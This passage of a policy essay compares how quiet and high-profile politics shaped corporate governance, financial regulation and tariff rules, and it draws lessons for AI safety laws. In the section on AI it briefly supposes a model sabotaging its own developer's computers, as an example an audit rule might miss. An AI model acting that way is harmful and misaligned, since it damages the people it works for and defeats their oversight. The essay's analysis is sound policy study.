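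The government was considering a stronger measure, a bill of late 1997 that would have let a court order a company to drop its takeover defences once a buyer had held 70% of the shares for at least a year. Even that was mild, since the buyer would already have owned more than two-thirds of the company throughout that year. In May 1999 the finance ministry reported that the issues were complex and needed more study before a decision.

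However, Eurofound's *Corporate governance* (1998) describes Dutch employers and unions as both fairly supportive of takeover defences, and says works councils and unions had so far sided with their own managers against buyers. Culpepper evidently rejects the explanation that an alliance of business and labour kept the defences in place, since *Quiet Politics and Business Power* has a chapter called "The Netherlands and the Myth of the Corporatist Coalition". But because unions and managers were on the same side, the Dutch case can't easily show how managers would have done against organised labour in a quiet setting.

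### The Cadbury Committee

Britain's Cadbury Committee had a similar membership, and Culpepper regards it as another example of managers writing their own rules. It published about twenty recommendations in 1992, after the collapse of several large companies, including Robert Maxwell's business empire and the bank BCCI. The code was voluntary, but the London Stock Exchange required listed companies to say whether they followed it and, if not, why. Outside auditors reviewed these statements, and the report raised the threat of lawsuits against companies that didn't comply.

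British companies changed their boards substantially, some within a year. De Jong and colleagues cite a study in which average company performance also improved, and they call the contrast with the Netherlands stark. A committee full of business people can therefore write a rule that changes what companies do, if someone checks compliance and companies have to explain themselves in public. But Britain had also just been through a run of scandals, and the Netherlands hadn't. With only two cases, we can't tell how much of the difference came from the listing rule and how much from investors who were already alarmed.

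Soon after Enron, accounting fraud came to light at the Dutch supermarket group Ahold. According to *Corporate Governance in the Netherlands*, a guide to the current Dutch code, the scandal sped up talks already under way among business groups, shareholders and pension funds. In March 2003 a new committee began work under Morris Tabaksblat, a former head of Unilever. It had a draft by July and a final code by December. The code contains over a hundred recommendations, according to Management Scope's *Good Governance*. From January 2004, the law required listed companies to follow the code or explain in their annual report why they hadn't.

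A business leader was again the chair and business groups still took part, so the change after the scandal was mostly in the legal force of the resulting rules, and even that had limits. *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) describes research on Dutch companies that had departed from the rules on certifying their accounts. How fully a company explained its departure was unrelated to the quality of its accounts, which suggests that investors put little pressure on companies with weak explanations. A later Dutch monitoring committee concluded that earlier surveys had overstated compliance.

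### Executive pay

Many voters have an opinion on executive pay, while few have one on takeover law. After the airline Swissair collapsed in 2001, the Swiss public learned how much managers had earned even as their companies failed. Campaigners gathered the 100,000 signatures needed for a national vote against "fat-cat salaries". Business opposed the proposal, but Morgan and Ibsen report that 67.9% of voters approved it in March 2013. The measure gave shareholders a binding vote on top pay and banned severance packages for top managers.

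Changing the law doesn't necessarily reduce pay. In 1993 the United States stopped companies from deducting more than $1 million of an executive's pay from their taxable profits unless the pay depended on performance. A company that paid its chief executive a $2 million salary lost the deduction on half of it, which cost $350,000 a year in extra tax at the 35% rate of the time. If it paid the second million in stock options, it kept the deduction. Companies cut salaries and increased incentive pay. In 2002, as Congress debated how to respond to Enron's collapse, some members blamed the cap for the stock options that had given executives a reason to inflate profits.

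Romano (2005), in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance*, expects managers to respond to any limit on one kind of pay by negotiating for another. She argues that the replacement will cost shareholders more, because the company would already have used it if it were the cheaper way to satisfy the manager. This assumes that shareholders had bargained hard over the original package. If managers had largely set their own pay while nobody was watching, a ban might remove a perk without leading to a replacement.

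Congress later gave shareholders an advisory vote on executive pay in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, its response to the financial crisis. Coates and Srinivasan found that fewer than 2% of public companies had lost such a vote. Some boards may have reduced their proposals to avoid losing, or shareholders may not have minded the pay. Research on these American rules has found more disclosure and changes in the form of pay, but not a fall in total pay. Public attention was enough to get Congress to pass a rule on pay, but companies still wrote the contracts.

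### Sarbanes-Oxley, a loud law that passed quickly

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a law on corporate fraud, passed in 2002 despite heavy coverage. It is a strong counterexample to the Secret Congress theory that such coverage makes bills hard to pass. Enron failed in December 2001, and the House passed a bill the following April. The Senate passed its own version unanimously in July, soon after the telephone company WorldCom admitted to a huge accounting fraud, and President Bush signed the act at the end of that month. Between June 2001 and June 2002, the share of Americans with strong confidence in big business had fallen from 28% to 20%, and an election was coming. Romano says Republicans abandoned their own bill for the Democrats' because they feared looking obstructive.

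Romano's complaint is about its quality. She calls four of its requirements "quack corporate governance" because legislators ignored research that was available to them.

The act required audit committees, the directors who oversee a company's accounts, to consist entirely of independent directors. Romano collected sixteen studies of audit committees. Ten found no benefit from complete independence, one had mixed results and five found a benefit, though she considered three of those unreliable. A few studies suggested that having a financial expert on the committee mattered more, but the act only made companies disclose whether they had one.

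The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also banned accounting firms from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audited, on the theory that an auditor won't challenge a lucrative client. Of 25 studies, 19 did not support that theory, and three of those 19 found that audits were better when the auditor also sold consulting. Five found that audits were worse, and one found this in only one version of its analysis.

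The Senate replaced a disclosure rule for company loans to executives with a ban, in an amendment it adopted without debate. Romano had little research to draw on in evaluating the ban, and only two studies had tried to assess the rule that chief executives must personally certify the accounts.

Her evidence comes from companies that chose their own committees, so the studies compared companies that differed in other ways. She partly acknowledges this weakness, saying it could make independence look more useful than it was. But it could also hide a real benefit if companies with shaky accounts brought in outsiders to reassure investors.

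The ideas weren't hasty, either. Congress had considered separating auditing from consulting in the 1970s, and Arthur Levitt, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), tried for years to ban the combination before settling for a partial ban in 2000. Romano concludes that campaigners attached old proposals to a scandal, though the proposals had little to do with it. Someone who shares Culpepper's view would say that the accounting firms blocked a reform while few people were watching and lost once the public cared.

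Which reading is better depends partly on how much one trusts the experts who opposed Levitt. A panel reviewed 126 audits, including 37 in which the auditor had also sold other services, and found no case where this had harmed the audit. But the body that created the panel was part of the accounting profession's system of self-regulation. The academic studies are harder to dismiss on those grounds.

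### Does reform wear away?

In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, Coffee (2012) replies to critics of laws passed after a crash. He starts from Olson's point that large groups organise badly. Investors are scattered, so the financial industry normally has the advantage over them. A crisis gives a politician or campaigner a reason to organise investors, and a law passes. Once the crisis is over, the industry regains its advantage. Officials carry out the law half-heartedly, then enforce it weakly, and eventually Congress cuts it back. Coffee calls this cycle the "Regulatory Sine Curve".

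Coffee accepts that laws passed in an emergency often contain mistakes, but says the industry usually gets the mistakes removed quickly. He worries more that the useful parts will be removed too. Romano, by contrast, would make the four requirements optional and have legislators routinely review all emergency laws. By Coffee's reasoning, a scheduled review would probably come when the industry was still interested in the law but the public no longer was.

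Coates and Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 studies of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and found that most of it was still in place in 2014. The act created a public board to oversee auditors, replacing a part-time body that audit firms dominated and that had held little authority since 1978. Only two of the new board's five members may be auditors, and it collects its own fees, so it doesn't depend on Congress for its yearly budget. By 2014 it had more than 600 staff. It is also exempt from open-meeting laws, so a law that drew wide public attention created a regulator that works rather quietly.

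Officials weakened section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which makes outside auditors assess a company's internal controls, the procedures that prevent fraud and error. Complying cost the thousand largest American companies an average of $5.9 million each in the first year. In 2007 the audit board let auditors concentrate on the biggest risks, and most companies in a later survey said this had cut their costs by at least a quarter. Audit fees also tracked each client's risk of fraud more closely. The change seems to have corrected a mistake. Congress had given the board the power to make such changes, which is better than having to wait for another law.

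The exemptions look more like the erosion Coffee describes. The SEC repeatedly postponed the outside assessment for companies worth less than $75 million, and Congress made the exemption permanent in 2010. Two years later, Congress let most newly listed companies delay the assessment for up to five years. The assessment cost small companies the most relative to their size. But the companies that left the stock market after the act were often small and had poor accounts, so the exemption may have covered some of the companies that most needed checking.

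Accounts improved after 2002. Companies manipulated profits less in their bookkeeping, although some did so by changing their actual spending instead, and auditors' share of detected frauds rose from 6% to 24%. Investment fell, as critics had warned, but the decline had begun by 1999 and affected exempt companies too. Since the act covered every large public company at once, researchers had no similar group to compare them with. Some compared companies just above and below the $75 million line and found more cautious accounts just above it. Coates and Srinivasan could not conclude whether the benefits exceeded the costs.

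Brown (2006), who defends the act in *Criticizing the Critics*, reaches a similar view. He concedes that the act was unevenly drafted and that Congress hadn't vetted it in the usual way, but he thinks it improved how companies were run.

### How the rules do on the five tests

| Rules | Coverage | Outside checking | Consequences of breach | Precision | Durability and revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
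| Peters recommendations, 1997 (quiet) | Listed companies | One survey, which 49 of 208 companies ignored | None | Weak: left boards' legal powers alone | A code with legal force replaced them by 2004 |
| Cadbury code, 1992 (after scandals) | Companies listed in London | Auditors reviewed compliance statements | Public explanation, possible lawsuits | Good: boards changed as intended | A model for later codes abroad |
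| Dutch code, 2003 (after scandals) | Dutch listed companies | Monitoring committees, with a gap from 2023 | Public explanation | Mixed: some explanations told investors little | Revised in 2008, 2016 and 2022 |
| American pay rules, 1993 and 2010 (noisy) | Public companies | Shareholder votes under the later rule | Lost tax deduction; no penalty for losing a vote | Poor: companies changed the form of pay | Coffee saw significant relaxation by 2012 |
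| Sarbanes-Oxley, 2002 (noisy) | Public companies, with exemptions for smaller ones | Strong: a regulator now inspects the auditors | Criminal penalties and discipline for audit firms | Mixed: little evidence for several requirements | Most parts survived; officials eased the costliest |

These grades are rough. Scandals appear to have done the most to strengthen checking and consequences, which companies tend to resist. They did less to make rules precise, and the pay rules suggest that public anger can be a poor guide to drafting. But scandals also reveal what went wrong, so new information may have improved the checks after Enron as much as public pressure did.

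### What carries over to AI

The lesson from Peters and Cadbury applies fairly directly to AI safety codes. Industry may well help write them, because it has much of the expertise, but it matters more whether someone outside the company checks compliance and what happens to a company that doesn't reply. California's law already does better than the Peters recommendations on the second point, because it has fines.

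Sarbanes-Oxley suggests that legislators who want to act quickly after an accident will use proposals that already exist. Advocates could therefore work out the details of an AI rule quietly and wait until an accident draws enough public attention to pass it. But the prepared rule might not fit the accident. For example, an audit requirement designed to catch dangerous biological knowledge in models would do little about a model that had sabotaged its own company's computers.

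Disclosure rules can also discourage honesty. Only about a third of the American companies that had to make major corrections to their accounts had previously reported a weakness in their controls. Those that had were more likely to face lawsuits and SEC penalties after the correction, perhaps because their managers could not claim ignorance. An AI developer that published its doubts about a model's safeguards could be in the same position after an accident, so a law might need to treat early reporting as a reason for leniency.

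Companies also change their behavior to stay below regulatory thresholds. Some kept their market value under $75 million to stay exempt from section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. An AI developer is unlikely to turn away revenue to stay under a $500 million threshold, but it might plan a training run to end just short of a computing limit.

Other features of corporate governance are missing from AI. Investors can punish a company by selling its shares, and in one study share prices fell about 1% when companies disclosed a weakness in their controls. Someone harmed by an AI model may own no shares in the developer and have no dealings with it. Accounting also had an established profession and agreed standards long before 2002, so Congress could order a new kind of audit and expect accountants to know how to begin.

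Researchers may find AI laws even harder to evaluate than Sarbanes-Oxley. With Sarbanes-Oxley, they could compare companies on either side of the $75 million threshold. But the same few large AI developers do business in California, New York and Illinois, so researchers studying Illinois's audits would have almost no similar developer to compare that isn't covered by the law.

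## Case histories from financial regulation

For about ten years before the 2008 financial crisis, banks and regulators wrote rules while few voters paid attention. For about two years after the crisis, almost everyone was paying attention, and then interest faded. The industry, the agencies and some of the people stayed the same throughout, so finance shows the effects of public attention better than corporate governance does. The comparison is still imperfect, because the crisis that made voters care also revealed which rules had failed.

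### A derivatives law during the Florida recount

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of oil. In a swap, a common kind of derivative, one party might pay a fixed interest rate while the other pays a rate that follows the market. Under American law, contracts that worked like futures had to trade on exchanges that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) supervised. Banks sold swaps privately anyway, and in 1993 the CFTC exempted most of them. Jickling (2003), in *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act (P.L. 106-554)*, explains that banks still worried because a court ruling that swaps were illegal futures might have made contracts worth trillions of dollars unenforceable.

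In 1998 the CFTC's chair, Brooksley Born, asked for public comment on whether the private market in swaps needed new rules. The Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the SEC urged Congress to stop her, and Congress barred the CFTC from changing its approach until the spring of 1999. Born left that June. In November the CFTC, under a new chair, joined the other three agencies in recommending that most swaps between sophisticated parties be placed outside its authority.

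The House passed a bill along these lines in October 2000, by 377 votes to 4 according to Voteview's *106th Congress > House > Vote 1146*. It stalled in the Senate over fears that it left banks' swaps too exposed to the CFTC, according to American Banker's *Legislative Update*. Senator Phil Gramm and Representative Thomas Ewing negotiated a new version, which appeared on 14 December, two days after the Supreme Court ended the presidential recount in Florida. The next day, the text went into an 11,000-page spending bill with little warning, according to Sunlight Foundation's *Read the Bill* (2009). The Senate Banking Committee's *Summary of Swaps Provisions in Commodity Futures Modernization Act* (2000) lists an exclusion from CFTC control for every product that banks commonly offered by 5 December.

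The act was politically quiet but not secret, since three House committees had worked on earlier versions that summer. It exempted financial derivatives from CFTC oversight if the parties were banks, other businesses or people with more than $10 million in assets. It also exempted private energy and metals contracts from most oversight, although some provisions against fraud and manipulation still applied. This second exemption went further than the four agencies had advised. They wanted to exempt only contracts that didn't involve commodities in finite supply, because traders can corner those. After Enron collapsed, critics called the exemption for energy contracts the "Enron loophole", and Congress tightened the rules on energy trading in 2008.

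Low attention didn't make the drafting of the Commodity Futures Modernization Act careless. The act removed the legal doubt it was meant to remove, and the four agencies strongly supported it in a letter printed in the Congressional Record (2001). But they agreed only after the official who had questioned the market had left. The first letter of support that Ewing (2000) entered into the record, as *Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000*, came from a coalition of commercial and investment banks.

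In September 2008 the insurer AIG faced ruin over credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults, and the Federal Reserve lent it $85 billion. Born (2013), who had served on the commission that investigated the crisis, blames decades of deregulation and failure to regulate new markets for making the financial system fragile. The 2000 act deserves only part of that blame, since the CFTC had already exempted most swaps and might never have reversed those exemptions. The act mainly stopped it from doing so without new legislation. The act also let dealers use clearing houses, which guarantee contracts if one side defaults, but did not require it. Jickling found that two years after the act, clearing houses had done little to change how dealers traded.

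### Basel II and the banks' own models

A bank's capital is mostly its shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before the bank fails. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central bankers and supervisors, sets international minimums. Under its 1988 rules, Basel I, a bank needed capital worth at least 8% of its assets, weighted for risk. A $100 million loan to a company counted in full and required $8 million of capital, while government bonds required none. Banks had an incentive to choose the riskiest loans within each category, because those earned more and needed no extra capital.

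In 1998 the Committee set out to replace these rules and promised to at least maintain the total capital in the system, a target it missed. Basel II, finished in 2004, let the largest banks use their own models to estimate the risk of their loans. In an American trial calculation, their minimum capital requirements fell by an average of 15.5%. In a later international trial, requirements fell by up to 26.7% for banks using their own models and rose by 1.7% for banks using a simpler method.

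Lall (2012), in *From failure to failure*, attributes this to which banks reached the Committee first. A former Committee chairman had helped found the Institute of International Finance (IIF), a lobby for large international banks, and its director was a close friend of the chairman at the time. The IIF was pressing for the use of banks' own models by 1997, before the talks opened. Bank of England economists saw "significant hurdles" in the idea, but by mid-2000 every member of the Committee had accepted it. America's small banks got involved only after a draft appeared in 2001, and an official of their association said that by then the approach was "already set in stone".

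The Committee granted other requests too. It dropped a proposed charge for the risks of credit derivatives after the derivatives industry objected. It also changed the rules for securitised loans, which banks bundle together and sell in slices. The first draft required $1.6 million of capital for $100 million of the safest-rated slices, but the final version required $560,000 for a bank using its own models. A former Committee member admitted that the relief on trading had gone too far, adding that "in good times, it's hard to go against the banks".

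Young (2012), in *Transnational regulatory capture?*, draws on archives and interviews with people involved and finds less capture. He agrees that lobbyists had unprecedented access, but finds that it didn't always give them influence, and that their influence sometimes made the rules stricter. In his earlier thesis, *Private sector influence and the international political economy of banking regulation* (2010), he found that campaigns did much worse when businesses disagreed with one another. Goldbach scored each participant's proposals against the final text. International banks had 17 proposals adopted and 26 rejected, while the Committee had 28 adopted and 17 rejected.

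These findings conflict less than they seem to. A count gives every proposal the same weight, so a bank that won the right to use its own models but lost ten arguments about reporting would have won only one in eleven, even though that win would save it billions. Lall, by contrast, follows a few important decisions that banks won, so his evidence shows little about how often they lost. Lall is more persuasive on how much the Committee conceded, and Young on how far lobbying explains those concessions.

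National loyalty may also explain some of it. *The political economy of financial regulation* uses leaked voting records to show that a regulator was 30% more likely to oppose a Basel proposal if its country's leading bank did. Lobbying could explain this, or the regulator and the bank could have seen the same problem with a rule.

Under Basel II, officials let banks measure their own risk. AI laws do something similar when they let each developer decide which test results count as dangerous. Basel II did not cause most of America's losses in the financial crisis, because American banks were still largely under older rules when the crisis began.

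### Capital rules while world leaders were watching

After the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, the leaders of the G20 countries took up bank capital rules themselves. The Basel Committee had not changed Basel II since the crisis began. Under pressure from the G20, it tightened its trading rules in July 2009 and published much tougher proposals, known as Basel III, that December. The IIF's director complained that "political forces are driving the reform agenda".

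In 2010 growth returned and the details went back to the Committee's closed subcommittees. The IIF warned that raising capital requirements by two percentage points would cut output in the eurozone, America and Japan by 3.1% by 2015. An official study estimated the loss at 0.38% over five years. The Committee still settled on less than many reformers wanted, and gave banks until 2019 to comply in full. It also set a loose new cap on borrowing, the leverage ratio, which let a bank hold assets worth 33 times its capital and would not become binding until at least 2018.

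Lall calls Basel III another failure, but it was much stricter than Basel II, even after its quiet stage weakened proposals drawn up under public pressure. The minimum for the best-quality capital rose from 2% to 7%, including a new buffer, and the definition of capital became stricter. American regulators also made a leverage ratio binding in 2018. Commain (2022) notes that Basel III introduced several demanding tools that the industry strongly opposed.

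### Goldman Sachs at the Senate

President Obama proposed an overhaul of American financial regulation in June 2009, and the House passed a version that December. Senate Republicans then blocked debate with a filibuster, which takes 60 votes to overcome. In April 2010 the SEC sued the investment bank Goldman Sachs over a mortgage investment it had sold, and a Senate subcommittee under Carl Levin called its executives to testify.

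Levin read out emails in which Goldman staff called a deal "shitty", then asked the chief financial officer, David Viniar, whether he felt anything when he heard them. Viniar answered that it was "very unfortunate to have on email". According to the British magazine Prospect, the filibuster collapsed almost overnight. The magazine quotes Culpepper and the political scientist Taeku Lee as saying that nobody in Congress had changed their mind about the substance of the bill. Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act in July.

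Republican opposition gave way under heavy coverage, which Yglesias and Bazelon would expect to stiffen it. Goldman had made the dispute look like a choice between banks and everyone else, and blocking the bill put Republicans on the banks' side. So attention can make either obstruction or compromise politically risky, depending on which one voters are likely to punish. But the SEC's lawsuit had already embarrassed Goldman, so it is hard to say how much the hearing achieved by itself.

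Culpepper and Lee, in *The Art of the Shitty Deal*, found that the hearings gave reporters a clear story about how Goldman had made money in the crisis, with its chief executive, Lloyd Blankfein, as the face of finance. In a 2016 online experiment, they compared people who read articles about Blankfein and Goldman's deals, people who read articles about Goldman and the regulation of conflicts of interest, and a control group. Those who read about Blankfein felt more negative, blamed banks more for the crisis and wanted more regulation of markets than the control group did.

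The experiment explains why a villain might be more useful to a campaign than a policy argument. It doesn't show that such readers wanted any particular rule, or that their opinions lasted. It also took place six years after the hearings, when many people had already made up their minds about banks. According to CORDIS's *The political and policy consequences of the financial crisis*, Culpepper's later project in six countries found that scandals raised demand for financial regulation but not for market regulation in general. Interviewed in Grossmann (2026), *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?*, Culpepper and Lee argue that scandals can break through when polarised parties agree on little else.

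### What attention added to the law

Some of Dodd-Frank's strongest provisions reversed the 2000 act. Dealers had to use clearing houses and exchanges for many derivatives. They also had to report all private trades to data repositories, and key market information became public, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Derivatives Regulation and Legislation Through the 111th Congress*. But the Treasury had sent Congress a draft of the derivatives rules in August 2009, eight months before the Goldman hearing. As with Sarbanes-Oxley, public anger helped pass proposals that officials already had.

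Public anger had more influence on the Volcker Rule. The rule, named after former Federal Reserve chairman Paul Volcker, bans banks from proprietary trading (betting with their own money) and limits their investments in hedge funds. Columbia Journalism Review's *Volcker Pushed Back* cites reports from early 2010 that the Senate would drop or significantly modify the rule, but it survived. Krawiec (2013), in *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"*, says the administration thought the rule unworkable and unnecessary, but accepted it to win over people who found the bill too soft on risky banks.

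Bets were hard to tell apart from market-making, in which a bank buys and sells so that its customers can trade. A bank that buys a bond to sell to a customer next week makes the same trade as a bank that buys it hoping the price will rise. Congress allowed market-making and left the agencies to decide how to distinguish the two.

The swaps push-out provision was cruder. It would have made banks move some swaps trading into separate companies or lose access to federal deposit insurance and emergency loans. Senator Blanche Lincoln added it in spring 2010, while facing a primary challenger from her left. Ben Bernanke of the Federal Reserve and Sheila Bair of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), who had strong reasons to want safer banks, warned that it could drive the trading into firms with weaker supervision. Congress narrowed the provision before passing it.

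Loose wording in Dodd-Frank also delayed position limits, which cap how much of a commodity a speculator may control. *He Who Makes the Rules* describes a CFTC commissioner, Bart Chilton, meeting four senior executives of a huge financial institution in late 2010 to discuss the limits. The agency adopted limits in 2011, and industry groups sued. A judge struck down the rule in 2012 because the law left it unclear whether the agency first had to show that limits were necessary. The CFTC didn't finish a replacement until 2020.

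### The Volcker Rule after the vote

Krawiec studied the period between the signing of Dodd-Frank and the agencies' first draft of the Volcker Rule in October 2011. Researchers can rarely see who meets officials at this stage, but the agencies had agreed to publish their meeting logs. She also analysed the roughly 8,000 comments the public sent to a new council of regulators before the council studied the rule.

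Copies or near-copies of one letter from a group of campaign organisations made up 91% of the comments (7,316), so the total may overstate public interest. The table leaves out these form letters.

| Participant | Meetings with agencies | Letters | Average words per letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks, fund managers and insurers | 351 | 34 | 2,685 |
| Industry's law firms | 35 | Not listed separately | |
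| Trade groups and lobbyists | 32 | 26 | 4,027 |
| Public interest, research and labour groups | 19 | 14 | 3,465 |
| Members of Congress and Paul Volcker | 12 | 7 | 2,651 |
| Academics and public intellectuals | 0 | 12 | 1,522 |
| Private individuals | 0 | 515 | 86 |

Most letters from individuals were angry, and few suggested how to define proprietary trading. One consisted only of the word "regulate". The longest industry letter ran to 19,500 words, and letters from banks and trade groups, excluding fund managers and insurers, averaged 3,852. Public interest groups wrote letters nearly as long as that average, so they could evidently do the technical work, but they had far less contact with officials. The industry and its lawyers accounted for 93.1% of the meetings. JPMorgan Chase alone had 27, compared with 31 for everyone outside the industry.

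These figures overstate the number of separate conversations because many of the meetings were group meetings. The logs for one in April 2011 list representatives of 27 financial institutions. But nearly all of the public interest groups' meetings were also joint, and none of the groups had the access of Blankfein, who met the SEC's chair with only two of her senior staff present.

Krawiec also expected businesses to oppose each other. Hedge funds compete with banks' trading desks and might have welcomed a strict rule, and large investors might have wanted protection from banks that bet against their own customers. Instead, hedge funds asked for a narrow rule because they wanted banks to invest in them, and large investors hardly took part. According to Young's account of Basel II, lobbying works best when businesses don't oppose each other.

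Her data stop at the draft and measure lobbying, not its effects. The later history is mixed. In 2012 traders at JPMorgan's London office lost more than $6 billion on what the bank described as hedging. The scandal brought new attention to the rulemaking, and the final rule of December 2013 was stricter about hedging than the draft. The 2011 draft had also drawn a better kind of public comment, including a 325-page letter from Occupy the SEC, a group that grew out of the Occupy Wall Street protests. In Truthout's *An Interview With Occupy the SEC About Their Volcker Rule Comment Letter*, the group's members explain why they rejected the banks' claim that the rule would make markets illiquid. But regulators put off parts of the rule until 2017, and in 2019 they loosened its trading restrictions.

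### A bank's draft in a spending bill

The push-out rule didn't last as long. In 2013 the House considered a bill to let banks keep most of the swaps that Dodd-Frank required them to move. In May the New York Times reported that Citigroup's recommendations made up more than 70 of the bill's 85 lines, and that legislators had copied two key paragraphs almost word for word. The House passed the bill in October by 292 votes to 122, with support from both parties, but the Senate didn't take it up.

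In December 2014 the same change went into a year-end spending bill, as the derivatives act had in 2000, but this time people noticed. Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the provision in a widely covered speech, and many House Democrats threatened to vote against the whole bill. The bill passed the House 219 to 206. Banks still had to move certain swaps based on bundled loans, but little else of the rule survived.

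Citigroup's drafting doesn't prove the change was bad. Bernanke and Bair had doubts about the rule from the start, and someone who agreed with them might have written a similar repeal. Still, a legislature that borrows 70 lines from a bank is unlikely to hear about remedies the bank would have liked less, such as keeping the swaps where they were and requiring more capital against them.

Putting the change in a spending bill also shielded it from public attention. Opponents could remove it only by risking a government shutdown, so legislators who disliked the change had a respectable reason to vote for the bill. Advocates who watch only for bills on their own subject would miss a change made this way.

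### The banks go public

Sometimes an industry wants a rule to attract political attention. In July 2023, a few months after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, American regulators proposed the last part of Basel III, which bankers called the "Basel III endgame". The regulators estimated that it would raise large banks' capital requirements by about 16%. It would also have stopped banks from using their own models for credit risk, reversing much of what the Institute of International Finance (IIF) had won more than twenty years before.

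Banks wrote long comments and met officials, as usual, but they also appealed to the public. Their trade groups bought television advertisements warning that mortgages, farm loans and small-business credit would cost more, and chief executives repeated the warning to the Senate that December. German banks had used the same small-business warning in Europe. The banks were losing the private argument with regulators, so their choice to go public fits Schattschneider's argument that the losing side in a private conflict tries to widen it.

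Some of the banks' public objections were fair. For home loans, the American draft required more capital than the international standard, and civil rights and housing groups also objected that this would hurt buyers with small deposits. In September 2024 Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve official in charge of supervision, announced a revision that eased the mortgage rules and cut the capital increase for the largest banks to about 9%. The agencies never formally issued it. After President Trump returned to office, Barr gave up the supervision post, and by early 2026 the new regulators were preparing a replacement that suited the banks better.

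The advertising was not the only reason the proposal failed. Two Federal Reserve governors had voted against it in 2023, before most of the campaign, and the 2024 election would probably have ended it anyway. Probably few voters formed an opinion about capital rules. But outside lobbying, which presses officials through the media and voters, can work if officials merely fear that voters will start to care. Public interest groups can make the same kind of threat, but they can seldom afford as many advertisements.

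### Where the rules lost strength

The most important losses under the quiet rules came early. Congress wrote the CFTC's lack of power into the 2000 act itself, and the Basel Committee accepted banks' own models before most people who might have objected knew about the idea. Later scrutiny could do little about either decision. Anyone who favors quiet negotiation as a way to get careful drafting should therefore worry most about who is present when officials choose the basic approach.

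Dodd-Frank lost more of its force after it passed, though some of the trouble came from its text. The clearing requirement, which officials had prepared before the hearings, is still in force. The Volcker Rule survives in a looser form, position limits arrived ten years late, and Congress repealed most of the push-out rule. Clearing may also have lasted because clearing houses earn fees from it and so have a reason to defend it. Coffee's cycle of reform and erosion fits the Volcker Rule better than it fits clearing.

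Continued public attention would have helped, but an agency can take years to write a rule, and supporters can't count on a trading scandal to renew interest at the right time. Krawiec cites Susan Webb Yackee, a scholar of rulemaking, who found that interest groups have less influence on a final rule when Congress pays more attention to it. Volcker and the rule's two Senate sponsors, Levin and Jeff Merkley, kept meeting with the agencies after most of the public had stopped paying attention. Similarly, the sponsors of an AI safety law could still be asking officials two years after the vote how they sort incident reports and whether anyone has read them.

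## Case histories from trade policy

In finance, quiet rule-making mostly favoured the banks. People usually cite trade to show the opposite, that officials make better policy when they are shielded from pressure, but historians and political scientists now dispute most of the story behind that claim. In that story, the US Congress set tariffs (taxes on imports) itself until it did so disastrously in 1930. Four years later it supposedly solved the problem by handing the task to the president, and tariffs fell for decades.

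### The tariff of 1930

Republicans promised in the 1928 election to help farmers by raising duties on imported food. The following January, a House committee began hearings on the whole tariff, product by product. *The Hawley-Smoot Tariff and the Great Depression, 1928–1932* (Irwin, 2017) describes 43 days and five nights of testimony from about 1,100 people, mostly small and medium-sized producers. Almost all wanted Congress to keep or raise the duties on goods that competed with theirs. The committee's Republicans then wrote the bill in private.

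Schattschneider studied these hearings in a 1935 book, *Politics, Pressures and the Tariff*. Hardly anyone came to oppose higher duties, though he had expected the two sides to be about equal. As with the sugar programme, a few producers gained a lot and everyone else lost a little. Producers also followed an unspoken rule that each could ask for a duty but it was unfair to oppose anyone else's, which Schattschneider called "reciprocal non-interference".

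In the Senate, any member could propose a new rate for any product. Democrats and Midwestern Republicans joined forces in late 1929 and cut many industrial duties. In March 1930 their coalition fell apart as senators traded votes. The Senate had set the duty on raw sugar at $1.75 per hundred pounds in January, and less than two months later raised it to $2.50. In *Log-Rolling and Economic Interests in the Passage of the Smoot-Hawley Tariff*, Irwin and the economist Randall Kroszner analysed the votes on individual products and found that senators with unrelated local interests had formed coalitions that raised rates.

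The Smoot-Hawley Tariff Act listed almost 3,300 items. Republicans said duties should make up the difference between American and foreign production costs. The government's Tariff Commission put that difference at 31% for canned tomatoes, but Congress set the duty at 50%.

Irwin thinks Schattschneider's account is misleading because it concentrates on the hearings and leaves out the many legislators who fought the bill on the floor. It also suggests that industry demanded the tariff, when business hadn't been pressing for one. Politicians offered higher duties to farmers, manufacturers took advantage of the opening, and party leaders lost control.

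The tariff also did less damage than many people think. It raised the average duty on taxed imports from about 36% to 41%, measured on the goods America imported in 1928. The average reached 59% in 1932, mainly because prices collapsed. Most duties were fixed sums, so a 50-cent duty on a $1 item would become a 100% tax if the price fell to 50 cents. Economic historians mostly blame the Great Depression on banking and monetary failures.

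Smoot-Hawley is a poor example of public attention spoiling a rule. The hearings were open, but the people with a reason to attend were producers, and the important deals happened in private. The wider public disliked the result. In one survey, 238 of 324 newspapers judged the bill to be against the national interest, and 1,028 economists signed a statement opposing it. The Senate still passed the bill, 44 to 42. Most of this opposition came after the committees had drafted the rates, and it may have made the vote closer.

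### Handing tariffs to the president

The Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act of 1934 let the president raise or cut any duty by up to half in agreements with other countries, without asking Congress to approve each one. *From Smoot-Hawley to Reciprocal Trade Agreements* (Irwin 1998) contrasts the act with the Smoot-Hawley tariff. The House committee heard 17 witnesses on the 1934 bill over five days. The bill was three pages long and passed in four months, while Smoot-Hawley took eighteen. Interest groups hardly took part, perhaps because nobody knew how the president would use the power. The House added an important safeguard by making the power expire after three years unless Congress renewed it.

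The State Department ran the negotiations. Its head, Cordell Hull, had long wanted freer trade, and his department had fewer ties to American producers than the Commerce Department did. A rival adviser to President Roosevelt, George Peek, wanted to protect American industry, but he resigned in 1935. If Peek had won, the same act could have produced much smaller tariff cuts.

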